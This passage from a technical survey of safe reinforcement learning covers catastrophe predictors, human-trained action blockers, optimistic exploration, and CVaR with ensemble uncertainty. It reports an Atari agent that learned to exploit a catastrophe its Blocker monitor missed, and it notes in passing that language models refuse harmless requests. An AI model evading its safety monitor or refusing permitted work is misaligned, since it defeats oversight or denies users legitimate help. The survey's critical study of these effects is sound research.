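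One remedy is a separate "fear model", which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. The algorithm permanently stores examples of dangerous states and draws half of each of the fear model's training batches from them. It multiplies the predicted probability by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the agent's training target. With this penalty, all agents in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the penalty raised scores but left the death rate about the same.

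Training on batches in which half the examples are dangerous prevents forgetting but can create false catastrophes. If 1 state in 10,000 is really dangerous, a model calibrated to these balanced batches will output a 0.99 probability of danger for states where the true probability is about 1%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most its weight times the share of time that the best policy spends in penalized states. In Adventure Seeker, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is 40, so a share of 0.1% limits the loss to 0.04. If false alarms raised the share to 10%, the bound would be 4, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest possible reward.

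*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents a later method that also keeps a memory of high-cost regions and adds a cost near them. The method reduces that added cost when the critic's estimates prove too high.

### Human-labelled catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent catastrophes from the start of training. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play an Atari game and blocked actions that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A small neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over. To avoid missed catastrophes, the researchers chose a low threshold for blocking, which caused more false alarms. Their procedure lets them raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game.

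The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were simple to define. In Road Runner, a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, and an early Blocker failed to prevent it. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. After 16 million frames, it learned to exploit a catastrophe that the Blocker missed. It ran along the top of the screen and waited in the corner for its pursuer, and the Blocker did not recognize this as dangerous.

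The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. They did not report what share of harmless actions the Blocker stopped, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the improvement.

The Pong experiment also gave evidence of forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes while it continued to learn. The rate fell to 0.3% when learning was switched off, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. Removing only the randomness raised the rate to 7.9%. The Blocker still stopped these attempts because it was a separate network.

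Avoidance also made labels harder to collect. In Space Invaders, after the human stopped an agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough shots at the other two barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. In Pong, about 1 observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes, so that only 1 observation in 100,000 was one, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

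### Optimistic exploration

Excess caution can keep an agent from doing its task. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some safe-learning methods keep costs low by keeping the agent in safe but unproductive regions. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called ORAC, which extends WCSAC.

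McCarthy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always costs 4. The cost limit is 5. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short route's mean cost is 3.8, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route meets the CVaR limit. WCSAC often took neither route. They attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost, though they do not report the estimates. An overestimate of just over 1 would put that route above the limit.

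ORAC trains several distributional cost critics and uses their disagreement to choose which actions to try:

1. For each quantile of cost, it takes the critics' average and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation.
2. It computes CVaR from these lowered quantiles, and adds a similar bonus for disagreement to the estimated reward.
3. It shifts the robot's next action toward higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, with less weight on cost if the optimistic CVaR is below the limit.

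The final policy still learns from the ordinary cost estimates. In the maze, there are two critics and the multiple is 2. In a simplified example, the critics estimate the long route's CVaR at 4.5 and 7.5. The average of 6 exceeds the limit, but the optimistic estimate is 6 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both critics predict 6, the optimistic estimate is also 6, so optimism does little to correct false catastrophes on which the critics agree.

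With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC learned the long route in all ten training runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC did so in eight and WCSAC in three. Ten runs per setting is a small sample, but ORAC did much better in both settings.

The gains were smaller in harder environments. On the navigation task PointButton1, with a limit of 10 at α = 0.5, ORAC lowered CVaR from 11.9 to 9.6 and reward from 14.2 to 13.9. At α = 0.25, it raised reward from 10.1 to 11.2 but also raised CVaR from 11.4 to 12.7. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

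ORAC's optimism can cause more accidents while the agent learns. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safe exploration, and they report no training costs. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports training costs in a driving simulator for ORAC-style exploration and for COX-Q, the paper's own method. COX-Q uses the same kind of critics but shortens or redirects exploratory steps that would raise estimated cost too much. In the table, unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

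| Driving task | Unsafe events in training, ORAC-style | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q | Timeouts in 2,000 tests, ORAC-style | Timeouts in 2,000 tests, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 | 1,665 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 3,589 | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 3,837 | 1,794 | 86 | 5 |

ORAC-style exploration caused two to three times as many unsafe events. It also did not reliably correct excess caution, since the trained car ran out of time in 44% of overtaking tests. These results come from one training run per method, with a cost limit close to zero. How well COX-Q limits unsafe exploration also depends on its cost estimates. In navigation tasks with rare costs, Li and colleagues found that critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents exceeded the cost limit.

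### Setting a threshold

A single threshold can't minimize both errors unless the model's scores separate disasters from harmless outcomes completely. Lowering it catches more disasters and causes more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on their relative cost. If p is the probability of disaster, blocking an action is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a missed disaster) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

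If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for p is about 0.1%. In the base-rate example, p is 9% for flagged outcomes, so blocking them all is worthwhile if a disaster is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. A model can thus be useful even when 91% of its flags are false. Some critics are designed to overestimate danger for this reason, as in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), but the harm from false alarms still accumulates, as when a language model refuses harmless requests.

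The CVaR estimate in that example was so poor because the model scored every flagged outcome as a certain disaster. If the model instead assigned the average cost of the flagged outcomes, 108, to each of them, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.001 would be 108, close to the true value of 118. This correction fails further into the tail, at α = 0.0001, where the estimate would still be 108 but the true CVaR is 1,000.

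A designer can also set the threshold to guarantee a maximum miss rate. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues do this by ranking the scores of known disasters, and they need as few as 1/ε data points for a miss rate of ε. If the threshold is the lowest score among 99 known disasters, the next disaster has at most a 1% chance of scoring lower, provided it comes from the same distribution. But when disasters occur once in 10,000 outcomes, finding 99 takes about a million outcomes.

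That guarantee does not limit false alarms, though Luo and colleagues observed few in tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fitted a warning system for a simulated quadcopter to 25 unsafe trajectories. Adding safe trajectories reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee on misses.

Optimization can invalidate the guarantee by leading the policy to new kinds of disaster, as in Road Runner. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a safety filter that becomes more cautious when its dynamics model's recent predictions have been wrong. But the filter can respond only to errors the robot has already observed.

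The best threshold also differs between training and deployment. In a simulator, a missed disaster does no harm and provides a useful example, so a high threshold makes sense. On a real road, the threshold should be much lower. A person could also review the actions that score between two thresholds. In the base-rate example, reviewing every flagged outcome would mean about 1,100 checks per million outcomes. At the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, that would take about 15 minutes, but the reviewer would never see the one disaster that the model scored as ordinary.

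## Risk from chance and risk from ignorance

If a delivery robot has an estimated 5% chance of falling on its next trip, it may fall on one trip in 20, or there may be a 5% chance that a design fault makes it fall on every trip. The uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the environment. In the second case it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and only this kind can be removed with more data. A tail measure that combines both kinds of uncertainty rates the two cases as equally risky on the next trip, even though that trip would reveal whether the robot has the fault.

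The boundary between risk from chance and risk from ignorance depends on what a model can observe. If a robot can't detect ice, its slips look random, but with a temperature sensor it could predict many of them.

### Dividing the variance

Let C be the cost of an action and M the correct model of the environment, which the designer doesn't know. The law of total variance, a standard identity, splits the variance of C in two:

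Var(C) = E[Var(C | M)] + Var(E[C | M])

The first term is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain if the designer knew which model was correct, averaged over the candidate models weighted by their probability. The second term is the epistemic part, which measures how much the expected cost differs across the candidate models.

Suppose that each time action A is taken, it independently has a 0.05 probability of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. Action B costs either 100 every time or 0 every time, and the designer gives the first possibility a probability of 0.05. Both actions have a mean cost of 5 and a variance of 475, but A's variance is all aleatoric and B's is all epistemic.

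The difference appears when trials are repeated. Over n trials, the variance of the total cost is n times the aleatoric term plus n² times the epistemic term, because independent accidents partly cancel while an error in the model recurs in every trial. Over 1,000 trials, A's total cost is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 690. B's total cost is either 0 or 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 21,800.

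The decomposition can miss disagreement about the tail. If one model predicts a cost of exactly 5 and another predicts a 5% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise no cost, both have an expected cost of 5. The epistemic term is therefore zero, even though only the second model predicts any chance of a disaster.

### One trial or many

Merging the two kinds of uncertainty is reasonable for a single irreversible choice. A single trial of either A or B has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.05. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who will have knee surgery only once or twice and so cares about the range of results from one procedure. It makes little difference to that patient whether a 5% risk comes from chance during the operation or from an undiagnosed condition. A patient might still prefer the risk from chance if its 5% figure is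 based on thousands of operations and the figure for the undiagnosed condition is only a doctor's guess.

When a choice is repeated, comparing single trials is misleading, and the better action depends on whether the designer can learn between trials. If 1,000 robots must act at once, the total cost has a CVaR at α = 0.05 of about 6,400 under A and 100,000 under B. If the trials come one after another, the designer can try B once, keep it if it costs nothing and otherwise switch to A. The expected total is then 0.05 × (100 + 999 × 5), or about 255, compared with 5,000 for always choosing A. The CVaR of the total also falls, from about 6,400 to 5,095, so even a designer who cares only about the tail should try B first.

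B can be the better choice even if the first failure destroys the robot, because over 20 trials A has a 64% chance of destroying it, while B's chance stays at 5%.

Researchers disagree about how an objective should treat the two kinds of uncertainty. For a single trial at α = 0.05, the actions have the following ratings under the main positions.

| Position | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
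| Merge them | CVaR of outcomes pooled across models | 100 | 100 |
| Penalize only ignorance | CVaR of the models' expected costs | 5 | 100 |
| Penalize only chance | Average of the models' CVaRs | 100 | 5 |
| Penalize chance and seek ignorance | CVaR under the most favourable model | 100 | 0 |

### Pooling predictions from several models

The usual way to combine risk from chance and risk from ignorance is to train several models that each predict a distribution of outcomes, pool their predictions with equal weight and compute the CVaR of the pool. The pooled CVaR doesn't show whether a 5% chance of disaster in the pool comes from all the models or only a few. At α = 0.05, it is 100 if five models each predict a 5% chance of a cost of 100, and also if four models predict no cost and the fifth predicts a 25% chance of a cost of 100.

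Comparing the pooled CVaR with the average of the models' separate CVaRs does distinguish these cases. The average is 100 in the first and 20 in the second. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove that the pooled CVaR is never lower than this average, and they call the difference the ensemble CVaR gap. The average uses the worst share α of outcomes from each model, which is one way to select a share α of the pool. The pooled CVaR uses the worst possible selection, which can come mostly from the pessimistic models. The gap can also reveal disagreement that the variance decomposition misses. For the two models with an expected cost of 5, the gap is 47.5 at α = 0.025.

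A small ensemble gives only a crude estimate of ignorance. If each of five models were a random draw from the designer's beliefs about B, no model would predict any danger in 77% of ensembles, and the pooled CVaR would be 0. In most of the others, one model would predict certain disaster, and the pooled probability of disaster would be 20%.

Stachowicz and Levine used a pooled CVaR to train a tenth-scale rally car to drive fast off-road. The car starts with a low speed limit, which the algorithm raises when the critics predict with high confidence that driving near it is safe. The algorithm also trains the critics to make widely spread predictions for actions beyond the limit. This method can reduce ignorance gradually, but only if the car has some safe actions to start from.

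Each method was also trained five times in simulation. Failure means a rollover in the two driving tasks and a running robot not staying upright in Cheetah. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm that does not account for tail risk.

| Task | Failures, soft actor-critic | Failures, RACER without its treatment of ignorance | Failures, full RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 287 | 122 | 69 |
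| Bumpy ground | 363 | 165 | 100 |
| Cheetah | 152 | 23 | 11 |

Full RACER also reached higher final speeds than soft actor-critic in all three tasks. Most of the reduction in failures remained without the treatment of ignorance, which suggests that aversion to chance and the gradual speed limit caused much of the reduction. Adding that treatment cut the remaining failures by about 40–50%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the extra training on actions beyond the limit. Speed fell sharply when α was 0.05 or less.

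In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the failure. The mean predicted return stayed high, but the pooled CVaR dropped immediately. On the real car, RACER failed twice during training, never above 2 m/s, while soft actor-critic failed four times, twice above that speed. RACER also reached a higher final speed, 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s for soft actor-critic. These counts are too small to reliably estimate how often either method fails.

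### Penalizing only ignorance

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue for focusing on ignorance in applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. With R for the return and M for the environment, it maximizes:

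(1/β) · log E[ exp( β · E[R | M] ) ]

The inner expected value averages over chance within each environment, and the outer one is taken over environments. A negative β makes the policy averse to differences in expected return between environments. When β is close to zero, the objective is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times the variance of expected return across environments, which is the epistemic term of the decomposition. The paper also defines an epistemic CVaR, which averages the expected returns of the worst fraction α of environments.

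For comparison, they describe an objective that averages the utility of the return over outcomes and then over environments. The two averages equal a single average over the pooled outcomes, so this objective treats risk from chance and risk from ignorance alike and rates A and B equally. They say, incorrectly, that it is sensitive only to chance.

The experiments provide little support for the approach. In a grid world, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically when averaged over about 100 runs. In an option-pricing task, the policies trained on epistemic CVaR and with β = −0.001 were too cautious, while those with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary policy. The stronger settings should have produced more caution, so something other than the objective, such as training noise, may explain the result.

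The objective also gives no protection against a risk that the designer understands perfectly, because without uncertainty about the model it reduces to the expected cost. The policy in the earlier example costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing otherwise. If the designer is certain of these figures, every candidate model gives an expected cost of 10, so the epistemic CVaR is also 10 and the policy meets a limit of 25.

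### Worst cases in offline training

A policy that trains on a fixed dataset can't resolve its ignorance before deployment, which strengthens the case for caution. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further than pooling and minimize the highest risk among all return distributions that are plausible given how much the critics disagree. Their method, MR-IQN, has three steps:

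1. It takes the lowest mean return and the highest standard deviation that any critic predicts.
2. It combines the critics' quantiles into one distribution and measures how far each critic's prediction is from it. The largest distance sets the tolerance.
3. Among distributions with the chosen mean and standard deviation, it finds the one with the highest risk that is within the tolerance of the most pessimistic critic.

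If the critics disagree enough, the tolerance stops mattering. In terms of cost, the highest possible CVaR is then

mean + standard deviation × √((1 − α)/α)

The policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1 the worst-case formula gives 100, which is the policy's true CVaR. At α = 0.01 it gives about 308, though the true CVaR is still 100. The worst-case value is therefore far too high in an extreme tail, even when the mean and standard deviation are exact.

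Yoo and Woo's main tests used α = 0.5. In a drone simulator with wind and obstacles, MR-IQN reached the goal in 88.0% of episodes and collided in 11.6%. A similar method that directly minimized the critics' estimated risk reached the goal in 81.8% and collided in 14.8%. In simulated currency trading, the average return over the worse half of episodes rose from 454 to 557, but the higher figure had a standard deviation of 173 across five training runs.

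The trading ablations are more convincing. The researchers added the worst-case calculation to four versions of the algorithm and trained each for two risk measures, and it improved the result in all eight comparisons. A different way of combining the critics' training targets helped more, though. It raised the simplest version's average over the worse half of outcomes from 154 to 476, while the worst-case calculation alone raised it to 278. In stock trading, where uncertainty was lower, the method barely changed the risk at α = 0.5 and reduced the mean return from 80.5 to 74.8. These results don't show how the method handles rare disasters, because at α = 0.5 the tail includes half of all outcomes.

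### Seeking out ignorance

When a policy can learn from its actions, avoiding everything unfamiliar preserves false catastrophes. Keramati and colleagues therefore combine aversion to chance with optimism about ignorance. Their algorithm predicts a distribution of returns for each action and changes it according to how often the agent has tried that action:

optimistic F(x) = max( F(x) − c/√n, 0 )

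Here F(x) is the estimated probability of a return of x or less, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the amount of optimism. The formula applies below the highest possible return, so it moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The agent then picks the action with the best CVaR.

Suppose an action has failed in 10% of trials and c is 0.5. After 25 trials, the shift is 0.1, so the algorithm treats the action as if it never failed. After 2,500 trials, the shift is 0.01 and the estimated failure rate is 9%. More trials reduce the algorithm's optimism but don't remove its aversion to chance.

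They tested the algorithm on simulated machine replacement, HIV treatment and insulin dosing, all at α = 0.25. It learned policies with a good CVaR faster than methods that explored by sometimes acting at random. For insulin dosing, they tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested on three others. The table shows the share of training episodes in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

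| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues suggest that optimism reduced severe episodes because the agent found a safe policy sooner. They recommend optimism where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

In the two-action example, the benefit of trying B depends on how much a failed experiment costs. If B's bad version cost 10,000 per trial instead of 100, trying B once would still lower the expected total cost as long as at least 105 trials followed. But it would lower the CVaR of the total at α = 0.05 only in runs longer than about 49,000 trials.

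### Does ensemble disagreement measure ignorance?

RACER and MR-IQN both assume that critics disagree more where they have learned less. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested this assumption for its own algorithm, which trains five cost critics and penalizes actions on which they disagree. Each critic predicts only an expected cost. The critics start from different random weights, and each skips a random 20% of the examples in every training batch.

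The researchers ran 15 trained policies, five on each of three simulated robot tasks, for 20 episodes each, for a total of 300 episodes and 223,607 steps. At each step, they compared the critics' disagreement with the error in their average prediction, measured against the discounted cost that actually followed. The tasks use an artificial cost that adds a small penalty for strong actions and jumps when the vector describing the robot's situation has a norm (overall size) above 15.

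The table reports a rank correlation, where 0 means no association, and three AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that a step of the given kind has higher disagreement than a step of another kind, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| What disagreement had to predict | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prediction error | Rank correlation | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.10 |
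| The largest 10% of errors | AUC | 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Steps with a cost jump | AUC | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Randomly altered actions | AUC | 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.61 |

Disagreement did not help find errors. It did identify cost jumps, but only seven of the 15 policies had steps both with and without them. That result may be partly an artefact of the task, because the jumps occur where the network's inputs are large, and separately trained networks often disagree on large inputs. Some of the measured error may arise because the policies acted with some randomness during training but not during testing.

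Hou and colleagues then tested more directly whether missing data causes disagreement. They kept the policies fixed, removed the 20% of steps with the largest observations from the data, and trained new critics on the rest. Control critics were trained on the same number of steps, drawn at random. On separate episodes, disagreement identified the removed region with an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.585 for the control. When they instead removed a region defined by a random combination of state and action features, the AUCs were 0.670 and 0.571. The differences remained when they added noise to the control critics' training targets, so disagreement responded more to missing data than to this kind of noise.

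However, removing data barely improved the association between disagreement and error. A likely reason is that all five critics learn from the same prediction of future cost, so a mistake in it moves them all in the same direction and leaves their disagreement unchanged. Across saved ensembles, the average correlation between two critics' predictions was 0.917. When the researchers instead trained critics on the costs that actually followed, removing the largest observations strengthened the association, but removing the other region did not clearly do so. RACER's critics each have their own training target, so their disagreement may be more informative, but this experiment did not test that.

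Hou and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for disagreement, a bonus for it, or neither. The table gives the average CVaR of cost per step at α = 0.05 over five training runs.

| Task | Penalty for disagreement | Disagreement ignored | Bonus for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.541 |
| Push1 | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.843 |
| Hopper | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

The penalty did not consistently reduce tail cost, and the bonus raised it on the two navigation tasks. Results varied widely between runs, and with 20 test episodes per policy, each CVaR is the cost of the single worst episode. The comparison is also uneven. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by λ, which was positive in only 14.2% of updates in the main experiments, and the penalty has no effect when λ is zero. The bonus is part of the reward, so it affects every update. Unlike the optimism that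 Keramati and colleagues use, the bonus has no built-in schedule that reduces it as the agent gains experience.

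## Noise in distributional and tail-weighted Bellman updates

Cost critics usually learn from their own predictions by a method called temporal-difference (TD) learning. With V(s) for the estimated future cost from state s, the update after a step from s to s′ is:

V(s) ← V(s) + h · [c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here c is the observed cost, γ is the discount factor, h is the step size, and c + γV(s′) is the target. Suppose a robot moves at no cost from a corridor, where the estimate is 10, to the top of a staircase, where the estimate is 50. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.1, the target is 49.5 and the corridor's estimate rises to about 14. These updates are called Bellman updates, after the equation that relates the expected cost from a state to the expected costs from the states that can follow it.

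### Updating quantiles

The most common type of distributional critic stores m quantiles for each state. The i-th quantile, θᵢ, estimates the cost at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), so ten quantiles have levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The next state's quantiles supply m targets, c + γθⱼ(s′), and each quantile moves according to how many of them lie below it:

θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + h · [τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ(s)]

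This is one step of quantile regression. At level 0.95, the estimate rises by 0.95h if every target is above it and falls by 0.05h if every target is below it. These movements cancel when 95% of the targets lie below the estimate, so the estimate is then their 95th percentile.

The update does not depend on how far away the targets are, so a single extreme cost cannot move a quantile by more than h. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang et al., 2023) found that this helps even when only the mean matters. It compared TD with the average of 128 learned quantiles in nine small environments. The quantile method was generally more accurate where transitions or rewards were random, but TD was far more accurate in the fully deterministic environment. In further tests, the quantile method was much more accurate when rewards had infinite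 variance.

For a tail quantile, the limited step also slows learning. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing. With h = 0.1, the estimate of its 95th percentile rises by an average of 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.9) = 0.005 per visit, so it needs about 20,000 visits to get from 0 to 100. A TD estimate with the same step size gets close to the mean of 10 within about 50 visits, then fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 7. Neural networks usually train with adaptive step sizes, which changes these figures.

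### Why tail quantiles are noisier

The variance of a quantile estimated from n independent costs is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n · f²)

where f is the probability density of costs at that quantile. When the density is low, few observed costs fall near the quantile, so its position is uncertain. For an exponential distribution with mean 10, the density at level τ is (1 − τ)/10. The variance is then 100/n at the median and 9,900/n at the 99th percentile, which is 99 times as much. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 costs.

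| Level | True quantile | Standard error | Relative to the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 23.0 | 0.9 | 4.1% |
| 0.99 | 46.1 | 3.1 | 6.8% |
| 0.999 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 14.5% |

Relative to the size of the costs, the noise is no greater at the 90th percentile than at the median. Tail quantiles aren't always noisier in absolute terms either. If costs are uniformly distributed, the density is the same everywhere and the estimated 99th percentile has only 4% of the variance of the estimated median.

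Quantiles are harder to estimate when there is a gap between ordinary costs and disasters. If each episode has a 1% chance of a disaster costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, the 99th percentile estimated from 1,000 episodes is 0 in about 58% of samples and 100 in the rest. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is steadier because it averages across the gap. Its true value is 10, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.

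Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023, *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*) observed this kind of uneven noise in a critic trained on a six-state chain. After 10,000 steps, the learned quantiles were accurate where returns were common but much less accurate in the tail and in a low-density region between two peaks. Quantiles also crossed more often in these regions, meaning the estimate for a higher level fell below the estimate for a lower one.

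### How errors pass from state to state

In TD learning, an error of e in the next state's estimate shifts the target by γe. In the distributional version, an error in an ordinary quantile of a rarely visited state can also become a tail error in a commonly visited one. Suppose a robot in a corridor ends up at the staircase on 10% of trips, and those trips all cost more than any of the others. The staircase costs then make up the worst tenth of the corridor's distribution, and the staircase's median becomes the corridor's 95th percentile. If the critic underestimates all staircase costs by 50, then without discounting the corridor's mean is 5 too low and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50 too low.

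Kuang and colleagues divide the error in a critic's mean estimate into three parts:

1. The learned quantiles have not fully matched their targets.
2. The targets come from a sample of next states, which differs from the true transition probabilities.
3. The estimates for the next states are themselves wrong, in part because a finite list of quantiles can't represent a distribution exactly.

By their formula, the third part equals γ times the average error at the next state, so it includes the first two kinds of error from that state as well as the error from the finite list. This contradicts their claim that the third part comes from the finite list alone and that enough quantiles would remove it.

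A small example isolates the effect of storing only a finite list of quantiles. From a starting state, an agent moves with equal probability to one of two final states. The final reward is uniform between 0 and 1 in the first and between 1/m and 1 + 1/m in the second. Suppose the critic has learned all m quantiles of both final states exactly. At the starting state, the true quantile at the lowest level, 1/(2m), is γ/m. The critic's update uses 2m equally likely targets, of which the lowest is γ/(2m) and the next two are both 3γ/(2m). The lowest target accounts for exactly 1/(2m) of the probability, so any number from γ/(2m) to 3γ/(2m) is a valid quantile at that level. Kuang and colleagues take the upper end, while the usual convention takes the lower end. With ten quantiles, the true value is 0.1γ and the learned one is 0.15γ or 0.05γ, an error of 50% either way. The highest quantile is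 off by the same amount, but its true value is γ, so the error is only 5%.

Such errors accumulate as each state learns from the next. For rewards between R_min and R_max, Rowland and colleagues prove that the mean of the learned quantiles, once training has converged, is off by at most

(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the range of possible returns, and the other reflects how errors accumulate. With costs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 128 quantiles, the bound is 39, compared with a largest possible discounted cost of 100. Actual errors were usually much smaller. Sixteen quantiles did about as well as 128 in the nine environments, and Rowland and colleagues consider tens of quantiles generally sufficient for estimating a mean.

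Tens of quantiles can be far too few for rare dangers. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of crashing at each of 50 steps, and a crash costs 100 and ends the episode. The chance of a crash during the episode is 39.5%, so without discounting the mean cost is 39.5 and CVaR at α = 0.25 is 100. The highest quantile level of a critic with 25 quantiles is 0.98. At the last step, 99% of the targets are 0, so all 25 quantiles converge to 0. One step earlier, the next state's quantiles are all 0 and only the immediate 1% chance remains, so these quantiles also converge to 0. This repeats back to the first step, so the critic predicts no cost for the entire episode, whereas an ordinary TD critic would converge to the correct mean.

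In this case, estimating the mean gives better protection than estimating the tail. A quantile critic needs more than 50 quantiles to represent an outcome with a 1% chance at all, and more than 500 for one with a 0.1% chance. Neural critics may fail less completely because they often use a smoothed version of the quantile update and share weights between states.

### CVaR of an episode and CVaR at every step

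There are two ways to apply CVaR to a sequence of steps. Whole-episode (static) CVaR is the average total cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Nested (dynamic) CVaR replaces the expected value in the Bellman equation with CVaR, so the risk ρ(s) of a state is the CVaR of c + γρ(s′) over the possible next steps. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) point out in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* that whole-episode measures are often easier to interpret, while nested ones naturally fit Bellman updates.

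Whole-episode CVaR and nested CVaR can give very different results at the same α. Suppose each of three steps has an independent 10% chance of an accident that costs 100. The mean total is 30. At α = 0.1, whole-episode CVaR is 129, because the worst tenth of episodes consists mostly of those with one or two accidents. Nested CVaR is 300, the total when every step has an accident. That path has a probability of only 0.001, but nested CVaR multiplies its weight by 10 at each step, so it determines the entire result. If a cost model underestimates the total for that path by 50, the mean falls by 0.05, whole-episode CVaR by 0.5 and nested CVaR by 50.

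Noise also builds up faster in the nested version. In the earlier example of a constant cost, noise with a standard deviation of 2 raised CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 3.5. Nested CVaR adds that amount at every step, or about 351 over 100 steps. Independent noise partly cancels when the costs are summed, so the episode total has a standard deviation of 20 and whole-episode CVaR is only about 35 too high.

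Nested CVaR has the advantage of time consistency, which means that a plan that is best at the start remains best when the agent applies the same measure again later. Whole-episode CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of an unavoidable crash costing 100 on its first step. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where route A has a 5% chance of costing 20 and is otherwise free, while route B always costs 12. At α = 0.1:

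| When the robot chooses | CVaR with route A | CVaR with route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 59.5 | 56 | B |
| At the junction | 10 | 12 | A |

Before the first step, crashes fill half of the tail, so only the worst 5.3% of outcomes from the junction count toward it. At the junction, the robot applies α = 0.1 again and averages over the worst 10% of outcomes from there, which makes A look better.

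### What a CVaR-greedy policy optimizes

A common policy based on a distributional critic picks, in every state, the action whose remaining cost has the lowest estimated CVaR. At the junction this policy takes route A, so it does not minimize whole-episode CVaR.

The greedy policy does not minimize nested CVaR either. Suppose the robot can choose between the three risky steps described above and a detour that always costs 200. The greedy policy compares 129 with 200 and takes the risky steps, but their nested CVaR is 300, so the detour is better by that measure. Even with a perfect critic, the greedy policy can therefore fail to optimize either measure. In each state it makes the best choice for the remaining cost, given the choices it will make later, but the resulting plan may not be the best one from the start.

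A policy can minimize whole-episode CVaR if it keeps track of the cost so far. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the problem into minimizing the expected amount by which total cost exceeds a threshold, which is an ordinary expected value. In the junction example, the best threshold is 12. Route A exceeds it by 0.4 on average and route B never does, so the robot takes B. With a fixed threshold, Bellman updates work again, but the critic must learn costs for every combination of state and cost so far, which leaves fewer examples of each.

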